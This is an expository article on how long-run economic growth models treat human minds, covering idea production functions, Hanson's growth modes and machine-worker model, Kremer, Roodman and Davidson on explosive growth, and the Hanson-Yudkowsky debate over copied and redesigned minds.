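# Modelling faster, copied and redesigned minds in long-run growth forecasts

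## How growth models represent human minds

Long-run growth forecasts estimate how much an economy will produce decades or centuries from now. Economists usually treat the human mind as a constant in these forecasts. In their models, populations grow and more people go into research, but each researcher thinks at the same speed and with the same kind of brain as earlier researchers. Some economists and AI researchers expect that people will one day copy minds, run them faster, enlarge them or redesign them. If that happens, a forecast that assumes a constant mind could be very wrong. Forecasters therefore have to choose between modelling changing minds, which would mean guessing many of the numbers, and assuming that minds stay fixed and relying on the past record.

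### From capital and labour to research

Growth models start from a production function, an equation that gives output from the things that go into making it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, use a common version:

Y = K^θ × (A × L)^(1−θ)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labour and A is technology. The exponent θ (theta), a number between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to capital. In a bakery, K would be the ovens, L the bakers and A everything the bakers know about baking. Doubling both the ovens and the bakers doubles the bread but leaves bread per baker unchanged. If the number of ovens per baker stays the same, only a rise in A increases bread per baker.

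Technology differs from capital and labour because everyone can use the same idea at once. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) illustrates this by comparing computers with a spreadsheet program. Equipping a million workers takes a million computers, but a programmer has to write the spreadsheet program only once. Income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, however many people share it. Jones assumes that more researchers find more ideas, just as more autoworkers make more cars.

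The idea production function puts this into an equation. It gives the rate of technical progress from research input and the technology already reached:

growth rate of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Jones writes the equation without the δ, which he absorbs into the units. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, keeps the δ and applies the equation to research on AI itself. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) also starts from the 1995 version of Jones's model. Economists who study ordinary growth and those who study AI thus both use the equation, and much of their disagreement is about what to put into it.

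A is the level of technology, which in the bakery might be the number of loaves a given baker can make per hour with a given oven. Economists can't count ideas across a whole economy, so they infer the growth of A from growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra capital and labour do not account for.

R, or research input, is the total research work done, measured in human-researcher equivalents. If four bakers spend all day testing recipes instead of baking, the bakery's R is four.

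δ (delta) converts research work into progress. Bread may be easier to improve than wine, in which case four people testing bread recipes will get further in a month than four people testing wines, and bread has the higher δ.

λ (lambda), the duplication parameter, measures how strongly progress responds to more research input. Two bakers who both spend Tuesday discovering that the dough needs a longer rest have made one discovery between them. If λ is 1, no effort goes to waste in this way and doubling the testers doubles the rate of progress. If λ is 0.75, doubling them raises it by about 68 percent. Bloom and colleagues use 1 for their main estimates and 0.75 as a check, and they note that economists have reached no consensus on the value.

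β (beta), idea difficulty, measures how quickly further progress gets harder as technology advances. A baker who starts weighing the flour instead of guessing gets a large improvement almost free. A bakery that already weighs, times and thermostats everything must work much harder for its next one percent. Each doubling of A divides the growth rate that a given amount of research can produce by 2^β. Jones puts β at about 3 for the US economy if λ is 1, so after technology doubles, the same researchers produce an eighth of the growth they did before.

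For computer chips β is only about 0.2, so each doubling of chip density lowers research productivity by 13 percent. Chip density doubled some twenty-one times between 1971 and 2014, and the compounded loss made a further doubling about 18 times as hard as it was in 1971. This matches the increase in research effort that Bloom and colleagues found while density kept doubling at a steady rate.

They estimated β for chips, crops, samples of firms and the whole economy, and found it above zero everywhere except in one of their two measures for cotton. When β is above zero, growth keeps slowing if R is constant. Steady growth needs R to keep rising, so a long-run forecast depends heavily on what the forecaster thinks can make it rise.

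### What research input contains

R can rise for several reasons, and it helps to write them separately:

R = number × speed × quality

The minds doing research can vary in number, speed (how much thinking each does in a day) and quality (how much a given amount of thinking achieves). In standard growth models, only the number varies without limit. In Jones's simple model, the population grows at a constant rate and a fixed fraction of it works in research, but speed does not appear. Such models make the fixed-mind assumption, which is that each mind's speed, size and design stay constant.

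The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2013) points out in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that people have made all the technological progress on record with essentially the same brain, about 1,250 cubic centimetres in volume. An economist who fits a model to the last two centuries loses little by leaving out the speed and design of brains, because neither changed. For the same reason, those two centuries hold almost no evidence about what would happen if either did.

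Researcher quality varies somewhat in these models, through differences in talent and schooling. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the wage of skilled workers, so a less talented recruit on lower pay adds less to research input, R. Jones attributes about a quarter of recent US growth to education, but argues that education cannot replace population as the source of permanent growth. Suppose each year of schooling makes a researcher 5 percent more productive and every researcher gets twenty years of it. Schooling then raises researchers' productivity by a constant factor, a doubling in his illustration, and the next generation, with the same twenty years, is no more productive than the last. For quality to keep growing indefinitely, children of parents with twice the education would have to learn twice as much per hour of school, and Jones finds essentially no evidence that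 they do.

The product has no separate term for brain size. A larger brain of the same design counts as higher quality if it gets more out of each hour of thinking. So quality covers both enlarging a mind and redesigning it, meaning changing how it works. Little is known about how the two compare. Yudkowsky cites a correlation of about 0.3 between brain size and general intelligence among living people, but warns that other causes, such as childhood nutrition, could account for part of it. A human brain is roughly four times as large as a chimpanzee's, but he thinks the difference between the species lies mostly in how the brain works.

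Multiplying the three terms is a contestable simplification, because it implies that greater numbers can make up for any shortfall in quality. Tadepalli objects that some number of first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, which he finds implausible. Yudkowsky similarly argues that no number of chimpanzees could match one human's intellectual output. Wages give some support for using a single total within the human range, since a laboratory that pays one researcher twice as much as another presumably expects about twice the work, but there is no comparable wage for a mind with a brain four times as large.

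Speed raises a different difficulty because the equation applies the exponent λ to the whole of R. One researcher at a thousand times normal speed therefore produces the same progress as a thousand researchers at normal speed. But λ accounts for duplicated work among people working in parallel, and a lone researcher has nobody else's work to duplicate. For a related reason, Yudkowsky expects higher returns from speed than from numbers. Some work has to happen in sequence, and many slow processors often can't imitate a fast one, though a fast one can imitate them.

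If minds ran on computers, there would also be a trade-off between the terms, because a given stock of hardware could run many minds, fewer but faster ones, or fewer but larger ones.

Writers on AI still often use a single total. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines smarter models, more efficient models and more computing power into one quantity of AI cognitive labour and compares its growth with that of human research effort. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from how much work it does on them per unit of computing power, so doing more work on those tasks cannot make up for the tasks AI cannot do. The three-way product is still useful for tracking which part of R can change in a given forecast.

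### Two kinds of black box

Engineers call a device a black box when they describe it only by its inputs and outputs. Growth models can treat the mind as a black box in two senses, which lead to very different forecasts.

In one sense, growth models again make the fixed-mind assumption, treating the mind as fixed in every respect. Each researcher produces a standard amount of research, so more research requires more people.

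In the other sense, nobody understands the mind, but engineers can still copy it and run it faster, just as someone who knows no Hungarian can copy a recording of a Hungarian speech and play it at double speed. An emulation, or em, is hypothetical software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. To make one, engineers would have to scan a brain and reproduce what its parts do, but they would not have to know why those parts together make someone a good chemist. The number and speed of minds could then rise a great deal while their design stayed the same as the scanned person's. In a copy-only model, people can duplicate minds cheaply but leave their design unchanged.

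A forecaster who says that minds are too poorly understood to model therefore has a reason to leave out redesign, but a much weaker one to leave out copying. Copying alone changes the structure of a growth model. The number of human workers grows as fast as people raise children. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) sets out a simple model in which the labour force also includes digital workers, whose number depends on how much of its output the economy invests in making them. Labour then accumulates through investment, as machines do.

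Redesign, which means changing how minds work internally, could also lead to an intelligence explosion, in which improved minds design still better minds and improvement accelerates. In the equation, progress in A would raise the quality of the researchers, which raises R, which speeds up progress in A. Whether this loop accelerates or dies away depends on how its strength compares with β. Yudkowsky distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, which might also occur in an economy full of copied but otherwise ordinary minds.

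### Origins of the dispute, and four positions

The mathematician I. J. Good introduced the phrase "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper on "ultraintelligent machines", which he argued would be better than people at designing machines. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson wrote "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence", which by Yudkowsky's account gave equations for an economy able to turn computers into skilled labour by running ems. Hanson and Yudkowsky brought the two lines of thought together in late 2008, in a long exchange of blog posts about whether generally intelligent AI systems would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collected the posts and a transcript of their 2011 in-person debate. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, also in that volume, restated the question in economic terms, as how much further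 improvement minds get when they reinvest their gains in faster, larger or better-designed minds.

That report includes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Hanson on whether omitting a factor from a model amounts to a claim about it. Yudkowsky had written that Hanson's scenario, in which all investment goes into more ems, seemed to imply low returns on better minds. Hanson replied that he had left those factors out of his model but did not think them negligible, and that it is usually impossible to build a model that includes everything important. Yudkowsky accepted the general point but answered that these particular omissions all make the growth forecast too low. His answer holds only if better minds would add much growth beyond what more minds would add, and the two disagreed about how anyone could know that in advance.

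Forecasters have since taken four broad positions:

- Extrapolate the growth record, including its past accelerations, without modelling minds at all, because theories about unfamiliar minds have no track record.
- Model copies of unchanged minds, because a great deal is known about how people work and almost nothing about how a redesigned mind would.
- Model the improvement of the minds themselves, because faster, larger and above all better-designed minds might matter far more than additional ones.
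- Expect other inputs, such as experiments, energy or tasks that resist automation, to limit what better minds can add, however good they become.

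## Forecasting from the growth record without modelling minds

Nobody has observed an economy run by copied or redesigned minds, but a forecaster can extrapolate from past world output without modelling how minds work. Economists have estimates of that output going back about two million years, though they become less reliable the further back they go.

The best argument for forecasting from the growth record alone is that world output has been much steadier than the things that produce it. *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson's article in IEEE Spectrum, explained why. A tractor has thousands of parts, so even a spectacular improvement in one of them makes the tractor only slightly better. The world economy has more interacting parts than anything else people have made, and builders and users make most of the improvements a little at a time, so total output changes smoothly. Technology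 changed enormously between 1950 and 2003, but Hanson could not find the effect of any single technology in the figures for world output. An economist who understood transistors perfectly in 1950 would probably have forecast world output no better than one who extended the past trend.

Hanson added in an essay, *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, that most big changes do not affect the growth rate. He reckoned that the causes that ever raised it could be counted on one hand, and in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky (reprinted in Hanson and Yudkowsky) he put them at no more than three. His list includes farming and industry but not fire, writing or computers. Anyone who expects a new kind of mind to change the growth rate is therefore claiming that it belongs with farming and industry, and Hanson wants strong evidence for that.

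### History as a sequence of growth modes

The growth record also includes a few accelerations, and Hanson built a forecast from them. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) divides history into a few long periods of steady exponential growth, called modes. Within a mode, output doubles in a fixed time.

No one kept accounts for most of those two million years. Hanson relied on the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred early output from population, on the grounds that people lived close to subsistence and output per person hardly changed. The resulting series has 54 points. Hanson fitted it in two ways. One model adds together four exponential curves. The other, which he preferred, combines three curves and allows the change from one mode to the next to be sharp or gradual. In his May 2000 revision the preferred model gives these figures (the speed-ups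 are the ratios of the doubling times):

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the mode before | Doublings during the mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | – | about 16 |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 145 times | more than 9.2 |

The top row gives the size of the largest brains, based on fossils. Hanson included it because an economy of humanlike creatures could not begin until there was a land animal with hands and a large enough brain.

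The figure of 6.3 years for industry looks wrong, since world output was then doubling about every 15 years. In the preferred model, the shift from farming to industry is so gradual that the world was still in the middle of it in 2000. The four-curve model does give 15 years, but it adds an earlier mode, doubling every 58 years, that Hanson found hard to interpret. He later used rounder doubling times of 225,000, 900 and 15 years, in a passage that *The Singularity and economic history* (2011) reproduces.

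To forecast how fast the economy would grow in the next mode, Hanson assumed that the next speed-up would resemble one of the earlier three. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each of those speed-ups gives a new doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. To forecast when the next mode would begin, he assumed that modes last for a similar number of doublings. Output had already doubled more times under industry than under hunting or farming, which would make the next mode overdue. If industry instead lasts for sixteen doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode would begin in 2072.

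A forecast that ignores how minds work can therefore be far from conservative. An economy that doubled every 2.3 weeks would grow several million-fold in a year. Hanson calculated that within six years of becoming noticeable, such a growth mode would multiply output by more than all growth since two million BC had.

The forecast for the next doubling time depends heavily on choices that can't be settled from the data. The four-curve model gives a range of 0.05 to 4 years. Hanson first announced his results in June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, and gave a range of one month to four years. By December 2000 he claimed only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time of days instead of years. The IEEE Spectrum article gives a week to a month and describes this as 60 to 250 times faster than today's 15 years. Dividing 15 years by those numbers gives three weeks to three months. A week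 to a month follows only if one starts from the 6.3 years of the preferred model.

Hanson also tested his models by refitting them using only data up to 1900. World output grew 37-fold over the next century. The four-curve model forecast 35-fold growth, while the preferred model forecast 22-fold, mainly because it dated the arrival of industry about forty years too late. He concluded that the method forecasts timing less accurately than growth rates. But industry was well under way by 1900, so the test doesn't show whether anyone can predict a new growth mode from earlier ones.

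A harder test would be to forecast from 1700, knowing only the first two speed-ups, which were factors of 150 and 250. Dividing the farming mode's doubling time of 909 years by these factors gives a next doubling time of about four to six years. The actual doubling time was 15 years, two and a half to four times as long, but the forecast was still far closer than the 900 years given by extending the farming trend. This is some evidence for the method, but it is limited because Hanson chose where to divide history after seeing how it went, and in the post *Testing My Growth Model* he called the data on the animal, forager and early farming eras pretty poor.

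### Accelerating growth from unchanged minds

Hanson's curves describe the accelerations without explaining them. Another family of models offers an explanation, also without assuming any change in individual minds. Suppose a village of a hundred people comes up with one useful idea in a century, such as a better plough. A region of ten thousand people might come up with a hundred, and everyone in it can use all of them. Better ploughs produce more food, so more children survive, and some of them grow up to have ideas. In the idea production function, research input rises because the number of minds rises, while their speed and quality stay the same.

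The economist Michael Kremer gave this account its best-known form in 1993. He assumed, following Malthus, that extra output went into extra people, so that income per person stayed about level. The growth rate then depends on size:

growth rate of y = s × y^B

Here y is population or total output, and s is a constant. B, which is unrelated to β, measures how strongly the growth rate responds to size. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is 1, a population twice as large grows twice as fast. Then if one doubling takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. Infinitely many doublings fit into 2,000 years, so the equation gives an infinite population on a definite date. Roodman (2020) reports in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that Kremer estimated B at 1.22 from population figures up to 1960.

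Kremer also found a natural experiment. Rising seas cut off Eurasia, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another about 10,000 years ago, when people in all five lived by hunting and gathering. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) reports that by 1500 the regions ranked in exactly the same order by level of technology as they had by initial population. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 120. But the more populous regions also had more land and more species to domesticate, so the ranking can't show that the number of minds made the difference. Davidson lists the question for further research.

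Roodman fitted a model of the same type to world output since 10,000 BCE and added random shocks, so that an epidemic or a change of climate could delay an invention by a thousand years. He estimated B at 0.55, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46 percent and the next doubling takes about two-thirds as long. Projected forward, the model reaches infinite output at a median date of 2047, with a probability of about 10^−69 that it never does.

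Roodman does not expect infinite output. He suggests the result could mean that output will yet rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or that growth might destroy some resource it depends on and go into reverse. He takes both readings to mean that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest. His theoretical work supports this view. When every input to production grows out of past output, steady growth almost never occurs. He ran one simulation with all the inputs except population set to 0.03117, and another with them set to 0.03107. The first economy took off around 1800, and the second fell into permanent poverty.

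An earlier extrapolation shows how these models fail. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted the equation to two thousand years of population estimates and predicted that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. As of October 2026 that date is weeks away, but world population growth had already slowed to about 1 percent a year by the time Roodman wrote.

The loop broke when extra output began to make people richer instead of more numerous. From about 1880, families in the richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, a change demographers call the demographic transition. Davidson considered a rival explanation, that growth stopped accelerating because ideas became harder to find. In several growth models, he found that growth would have kept accelerating despite this if population had continued to rise with output. Once population stopped doing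 so, acceleration would have ended even if ideas had stayed much easier to find. The demographic explanation doesn't require any change in how people think, though Davidson remains somewhat unsure of the cause.

Smooth acceleration and Hanson's sequence of jumps are different interpretations of much the same data. Hanson reports an average error of 1.7 percent for his preferred model, against 10 percent for the best smoothly accelerating curve, which went to infinity in 2004. A commenter on Ben Garfinkel's post *Does economic history point toward a singularity* objected that Hanson, like almost everyone else in this literature, never specified a statistical model for judging the fit. Roodman does specify one, and for most dates actual output falls near the middle of the range his model gives. But growth around the Industrial Revolution was faster than is likely under his model, which counts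 in favour of jumps. Estimates for the period before 1500 are too uncertain to show which interpretation is right.

### Explosive, steady and agnostic readings

In his report, Davidson asks how much weight a forecaster should give to each reading. He defines explosive growth as world output growing by more than 30 percent a year, and asks whether it will happen by 2100.

The case for explosive growth rests on past acceleration. Growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, and a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent. If the pattern continues, growth will reach 30 percent within decades. Roodman's model gives 2043 as the median for the first explosive year, with an 80 percent range of 2034 to 2065. Davidson distrusts these dates because models of this type assume that higher output still leads to a larger population, and typically imply that growth should already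 be about 7 percent. When he anchored the projection to actual recent growth of about 3.5 percent, explosive growth arrived about forty years later.

On the steady reading, income per person in the leading economies has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years and will keep growing at about that rate. Economists tend to agree. In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every expert thought it 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year, on average, to 2100. However, the survey's organisers had shown them growth figures only for 1900 to 2000 and had not asked about extreme outcomes.

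Davidson looked for a theory that would explain why growth should stay steady and found the candidates weak. Most of them yield constant growth only if some parameter has one exact value, and otherwise yield explosive growth or stagnation. He put a probability of about 75 percent on the explanation that growth held up because the number of researchers kept rising. But the United Nations expects population growth to slow this century, so if that explanation is right, economic growth should slow too rather than continue at 2 percent for another century.

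Two papers on productivity reach a similar forecast by a different method. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, found that total factor productivity rises by a roughly constant amount each year, whereas growth theory assumes a constant percentage. If productivity starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent in the first year but by only 1 percent fifty years later, when it has reached 200. Over a longer history, Philippon found that the yearly gain jumped around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, confirmed the additive pattern and found that professional forecasts also fit it better than constant-percentage growth. Because such jumps have happened before, though rarely, another is possible, but the pattern doesn't show when it would come or how large it would be.

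Davidson calls the agnostic reading the "ignorance story". Growth has risen greatly in the past and nobody is sure why, so 120 years of steady growth can't rule out another rise. He thinks anyone who distrusts all growth models should adopt this view. It is hard to fault, but it doesn't produce a numerical forecast.

In his conclusion, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth this century above 10 percent. He combines two estimates: a chance of more than 30 percent that developers build AI able to replace human workers in time, and a chance of more than one in three that growth then explodes. (An appendix puts the overall chance at about 30 percent.) The growth record is relevant only to the second estimate. It matters there because such AI would restore the old loop by letting output produce workers again. Without such AI, Davidson expects growth to slow.

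### The outside view and the Lucas critique

Hanson defends extrapolation with a finding from psychology. When people predict when they will finish their Christmas shopping, they give a date that is far too early, and they do worse the more vividly they picture the details. The date they finished last year is a better guide. Psychologists call a forecast based on the details of a case the inside view and a forecast based on the record of similar cases the outside view. In a 2008 post that Yudkowsky quotes at length, Hanson complained that almost everything written about a coming leap in machine intelligence took the inside view. He wrote that people forget how quickly errors accumulate in a chain of detailed reasoning. A story with ten steps, each 90 percent likely, has about a one in three chance of being right throughout.

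Hanson's other rule was to test new concepts on familiar cases before applying them to unfamiliar ones. Anybody can invent a quantity such as "optimisation power", but nobody can check its usefulness against the distant future. He applied the rule to the idea that a small group could race ahead of the world by using its tools to improve its tools. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who proposed doing this with computers in 1962. In 1968 Engelbart's team gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. But its tools never made it radically more productive, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. In comments that he and Yudkowsky reprint, Yudkowsky attributed the failure to how little the team's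 output fed back into its own abilities, since better tools left the engineers with the same brains.

Economics also has a standard warning against extrapolation. In the 1960s economists relied on the Phillips curve, a measured link between lower unemployment and higher inflation. The link had formed while the US central bank was holding inflation down. When the bank let inflation rise to reduce unemployment, employers and workers came to expect inflation, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas drew the general lesson in 1976 that a trend may break when its underlying causes change, so forecasters should model the causes. Yudkowsky applies this Lucas critique to growth, arguing that nobody should expect trends produced by near-constant brains to continue once brains change.

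Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a 2001 exchange with the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Kurzweil's graph showed a $1,000 computer matching a human brain, then becoming a thousand times as powerful, then a billion times, all on the same trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend produced by human engineers to a period when minds a billion times as powerful might be doing the engineering. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was what would keep Moore's law going.

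That answer requires chips to become harder to improve exactly as fast as their designers get better, and Yudkowsky saw no reason to expect such a coincidence. He thought the eighteen-month doubling reflects how fast engineers work through a difficult problem, so faster engineers should take less time, and even less if they ran on the chips they were improving. His extreme case is a mind that thinks a million times as fast as a person, completing a year of thought in 31 seconds. It seems odd to expect such minds to take the usual eighteen months to develop the next generation of chips.

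Bloom and colleagues have measured how much harder chips became to improve, and Moore's law held its pace only because research effort grew to match. The concept of difficulty has thus met Hanson's own test on a familiar case. A defender of the trend could still object that engineers count transistors, whereas nobody measures "difficulty" or "knowledge". Yudkowsky raised this objection himself, but it has less force now than it did in 2013, before the measurement by Bloom and colleagues. Economists still have no such measurement of how chip progress responds when the researchers themselves get faster or better.

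### Choosing what to compare

The outside view also requires choosing a reference class of similar cases, and Yudkowsky complains that every forecaster picks a different one. Kurzweil chose Moore's law, and Hanson chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Someone in an online discussion chose beliefs in the coming of a new world, which have never come true, and accused anyone who disagreed of taking the inside view. Yudkowsky accepts that the method works for this year's Christmas shopping, because it closely resembles last year's. He expects it to work badly when the new case differs more from the old ones than they do from one another, and he regards the disagreement over reference classes as a sign that this has happened. He also doubts that anyone knows enough to put the next doubling time between a month and a year.

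Hanson foresaw part of this, predicting that people would explain why the next transition was an exception, as investors had explained why the old rules did not apply to internet companies. He is forecasting a change in the growth rate of the world economy and compares it with earlier changes in that rate, so his choice of reference class is less arbitrary than it looks. His most modest defence, in IEEE Spectrum, is that it would be foolish to be confident that the pattern will continue, but also foolish to ignore it.

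The Lucas critique weakens Kurzweil's forecast more than Hanson's. Kurzweil extended one trend through a change in what drives it. Hanson's pattern already spans such changes, since farming and industry each replaced what had driven growth before, and in his preferred model the speed-ups were still within a factor of two of each other. But he has only three speed-ups, and his data include no redesigned minds. Brains in the human line did roughly triple in size during the hunting mode, but this happened through natural selection over some two million years, so it is little evidence of what engineers might do in ten years.

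Yudkowsky's alternative is weaker in that it predicts only a direction, upwards, and no doubling time, as he concedes. He also concedes that complicated causal models are hard to fit to limited data. Hanson gives a specific number, so his forecast can be tested.

The demographic transition is the clearest case for the Lucas critique in the growth record. Von Foerster's curve fitted two thousand years of data, then failed because the cause of the growth had changed. A forecaster could have allowed for that failure by asking whether people would keep having more children as their incomes rose. That question concerns the number of minds and requires no theory of how they work. Hanson asked a similar question about the next growth mode. Wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he reasoned that only something able to replace or greatly improve human labour could speed up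 the whole economy. He thought emulations were the most likely candidate.

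## Growth from copying unchanged human minds

In a 2012 talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson argued that today's economy is held back because nobody can produce skilled people as quickly as factories make machines. A worker with a thousand machines produces little more than the same worker with five hundred, so extra machines soon stop being worth buying. If factories could also make something that does the worker's job, the economy could escape this limit, even if the new workers thought exactly as people do now.

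### Hanson's model of machine workers

Hanson had put the argument into equations in 1998. His paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* starts from a standard production function and separates computers from other capital:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × M^c

Y is output, A is technology and L is labour, as before. M is ordinary computers, and K is everything else people can accumulate, including factories and education. The exponents a, b and c set how strongly output responds to each input. Labour can come from two sources:

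L = H + U

H is human labour. U is labour by machines intelligent enough to take over a person's job, whether emulations or some other kind of AI. An ordinary computer makes an accountant more productive, while a machine worker replaces her. Ordinary computers and machine workers run on the same hardware, which gets cheaper every year.

Anyone who buys a computer can use it in the ordinary way or run a machine worker on it, and will choose whichever earns more. While computers are expensive, a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody makes one and U is zero. Ordinary computers raise output during this phase, and wages rise along with output per person. Eventually computers become so cheap that a machine worker can pay for itself at the going wage. Investors then make machine workers until both uses of a computer earn the same, which ties the wage to the cost of hardware:

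wage = price of a computer × (interest rate + rate at which computers get cheaper)

The second rate is there because a buyer could wait for a lower price. Suppose a computer costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5 percent and computer prices fall by 35 percent a year. The computer has to earn about $4,000 in its first year to be worth buying now. A year later, a new one costs about $7,000 and has to earn only $2,800, so a person doing the same job can't charge more than that.

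Hanson then derives the growth rate of output in each phase:

without machine workers: growth = (g + a × n + c × p) ÷ (1 − b − c)

with machine workers: growth = (g + (a + c) × p) ÷ (1 − a − b − c)

Here g is the growth rate of general technology, n is the growth rate of the human population and p is the rate at which computers get cheaper. With machine workers, labour's exponent a multiplies p instead of n in the numerator, because the economy can expand its workforce as computers get cheaper, without waiting for children to grow up. In the denominator, a is also subtracted from 1, because the economy can invest part of its output in making workers.

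Hanson chose values he considered conservative: 0.25 for a, 0.5 for b and 0.02 for c, with general technology growing by 1 percent a year and the human population by 1.5 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, which makes p about 35 percent. Output then grows by 4.3 percent a year without machine workers and by 45 percent with them, a continuous rate that compounds to 57 percent over a year. The larger numerator multiplies growth by about five, and the smaller denominator roughly doubles the result.

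The table shows how the doubling time varies. The first four values are Hanson's, and the last comes from setting p to zero in his equation.

| Assumptions | Growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers in every job | 45% | 18 months |
| As above, with all three exponents a fifth higher | about 150% | under 6 months |
| Machine workers, but some jobs only for people | about 31% | 27 months |
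| Machine workers in every job, but computers stop getting cheaper | 4.3% | 16 years |

Hanson's exponents add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by about 70 percent. Growth theorists often assume that doubling every input at least doubles output, which is one reason he calls his estimate conservative.

The last row shows that the acceleration depends heavily on falling computer prices. If computers stopped getting cheaper, an economy full of machine workers would grow no faster than the 1998 economy did in the model. Copying would still raise the growth rate by half, from the 2.9 percent expected without machine workers, but that is much less than a tenfold rise.

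In the main version, computers get cheaper at a fixed rate whatever happens in the economy. Hanson also tried a version in which people get better at making things the more they have made, and set its parameters to reproduce the 16-year doubling time. In this version, machines have to take over very little of labour's role to transform growth. When a falls from 0.25 to 0.241, the doubling time drops to 13 months. At 0.24, growth accelerates indefinitely. Copying unchanged minds can therefore produce explosive growth in the model if progress in computing depends on how many computers people make. Hanson said in 2012 that he was counting on such a link. But because so small a change in a separates ordinary growth from an explosion, the model is a poor guide to how likely an explosion is.

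### Wages and ownership

Economists have disagreed since David Ricardo in 1821 about whether machines raise or lower wages, and Hanson's model explains how they can do either. Jobs complement one another, so a machine that does one job well makes the remaining jobs more valuable. A machine can also replace the person doing a job. While computers do few jobs, the first effect is larger and wages rise. Once computers do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, halving every two years.

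Total pay still grows, because the number of workers rises faster than the wage falls. Labour earns a constant share of output in the model, so with output growing by 45 percent a year and wages falling by 35 percent, the number of workers has to grow by about 80 percent a year. The workforce therefore grows much faster than computers get cheaper. Hanson calls the implications Malthusian. Wages might fall below what a person needs to survive, if a machine can run on less.

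People could still become much richer if they kept a constant share of the capital, since their income from it would grow with output. The model assumes this share but includes no mechanism for keeping it. People might also keep some work, because customers may value being served by a real person. If this kept *a* at 0.05 instead of zero, human wages would rise with output again. Hanson's forecast of falling wages therefore depends on machines being able to take over nearly all work.

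The simplest model switches abruptly from one phase to the other. Hanson also built a version with a continuous range of jobs, ordered by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers first take the jobs where people have the smallest advantage, so machine intelligence has no single arrival date. Machines could still go from doing a quarter of all jobs to three-quarters in four years if people's advantage at the job three-quarters of the way up the range is three times their advantage at the job one-quarter of the way up. This assumes that computer prices halve every two years and that output per person grows by 22 percent a year over those four years.

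Hanson's work on growth modes gave some support to his growth figures. Its median forecast at the time was that the economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed without any such acceleration. This is evidence against his date for the transition, but not against the equations, which apply only once machine workers are cheap.

### What emulations hold fixed

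The 1998 model doesn't specify what the machine workers are like. Hanson described one kind, emulations (ems), first in talks and papers and then in his book *The Age of Em* (2016). His account assumes, as the 2012 talk explains, that engineers have to treat an em as an "opaque black box" that they either run or don't. They can't extract the part that handles music, combine parts of different people or merge two copies that have diverged. They can find cheaper ways to run the same mind, and in his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, Hanson expected the cost to fall by several orders of magnitude before further savings became hard to find.

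The number of ems can vary almost without limit. A firm trains one em and then makes as many copies as it has work for, many of them short-lived. Hanson's example is a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself each morning. Every copy does a two-hour job, and then all but one end. The remaining copy takes the rest of the day off and remembers working only two hours a day, although the copies together work two thousand.

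Employers would also choose whom to scan. Hanson expects them to pick the smartest and most conscientious people, and those who adapt best to life as an em. A few hundred people out of seven billion might supply almost all the copies.

Ems can also run at different speeds. Hanson assumes that the cost of running an em is roughly proportional to its speed, up to about ten million times human speed. One em at a thousand times normal speed then costs about the same as a thousand ems at normal speed, so running ems faster does not provide more hours of thought for the same money. It does help with work that is hard to divide. In a firm of 341 people where each boss has four subordinates, the top 21 managers spend most of their time in meetings with one another. Hanson would replace all 21 with one em running 21 times as fast. Signals take time to travel, which limits how far apart fast ems can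 be when they work together. An em at 256 times human speed could hold a virtual meeting without noticeable delay only with ems within about 60 kilometres, and at 16 million times human speed the limit is a metre.

Hanson restricts himself to unchanged minds so that he can use what people already know about minds. An em remembers being human and has the usual human traits, including falling in love and gossiping, so he can apply ordinary economics and social science to it. When an audience member suggested that minds would eventually merge, Hanson agreed that something like this would probably happen, but said it would then be hard to know what counted as an individual. He had also restricted himself to unchanged minds in 2008, writing in the posts that he and Yudkowsky collected that his experience in AI research led him to expect reorganising minds to be very hard.

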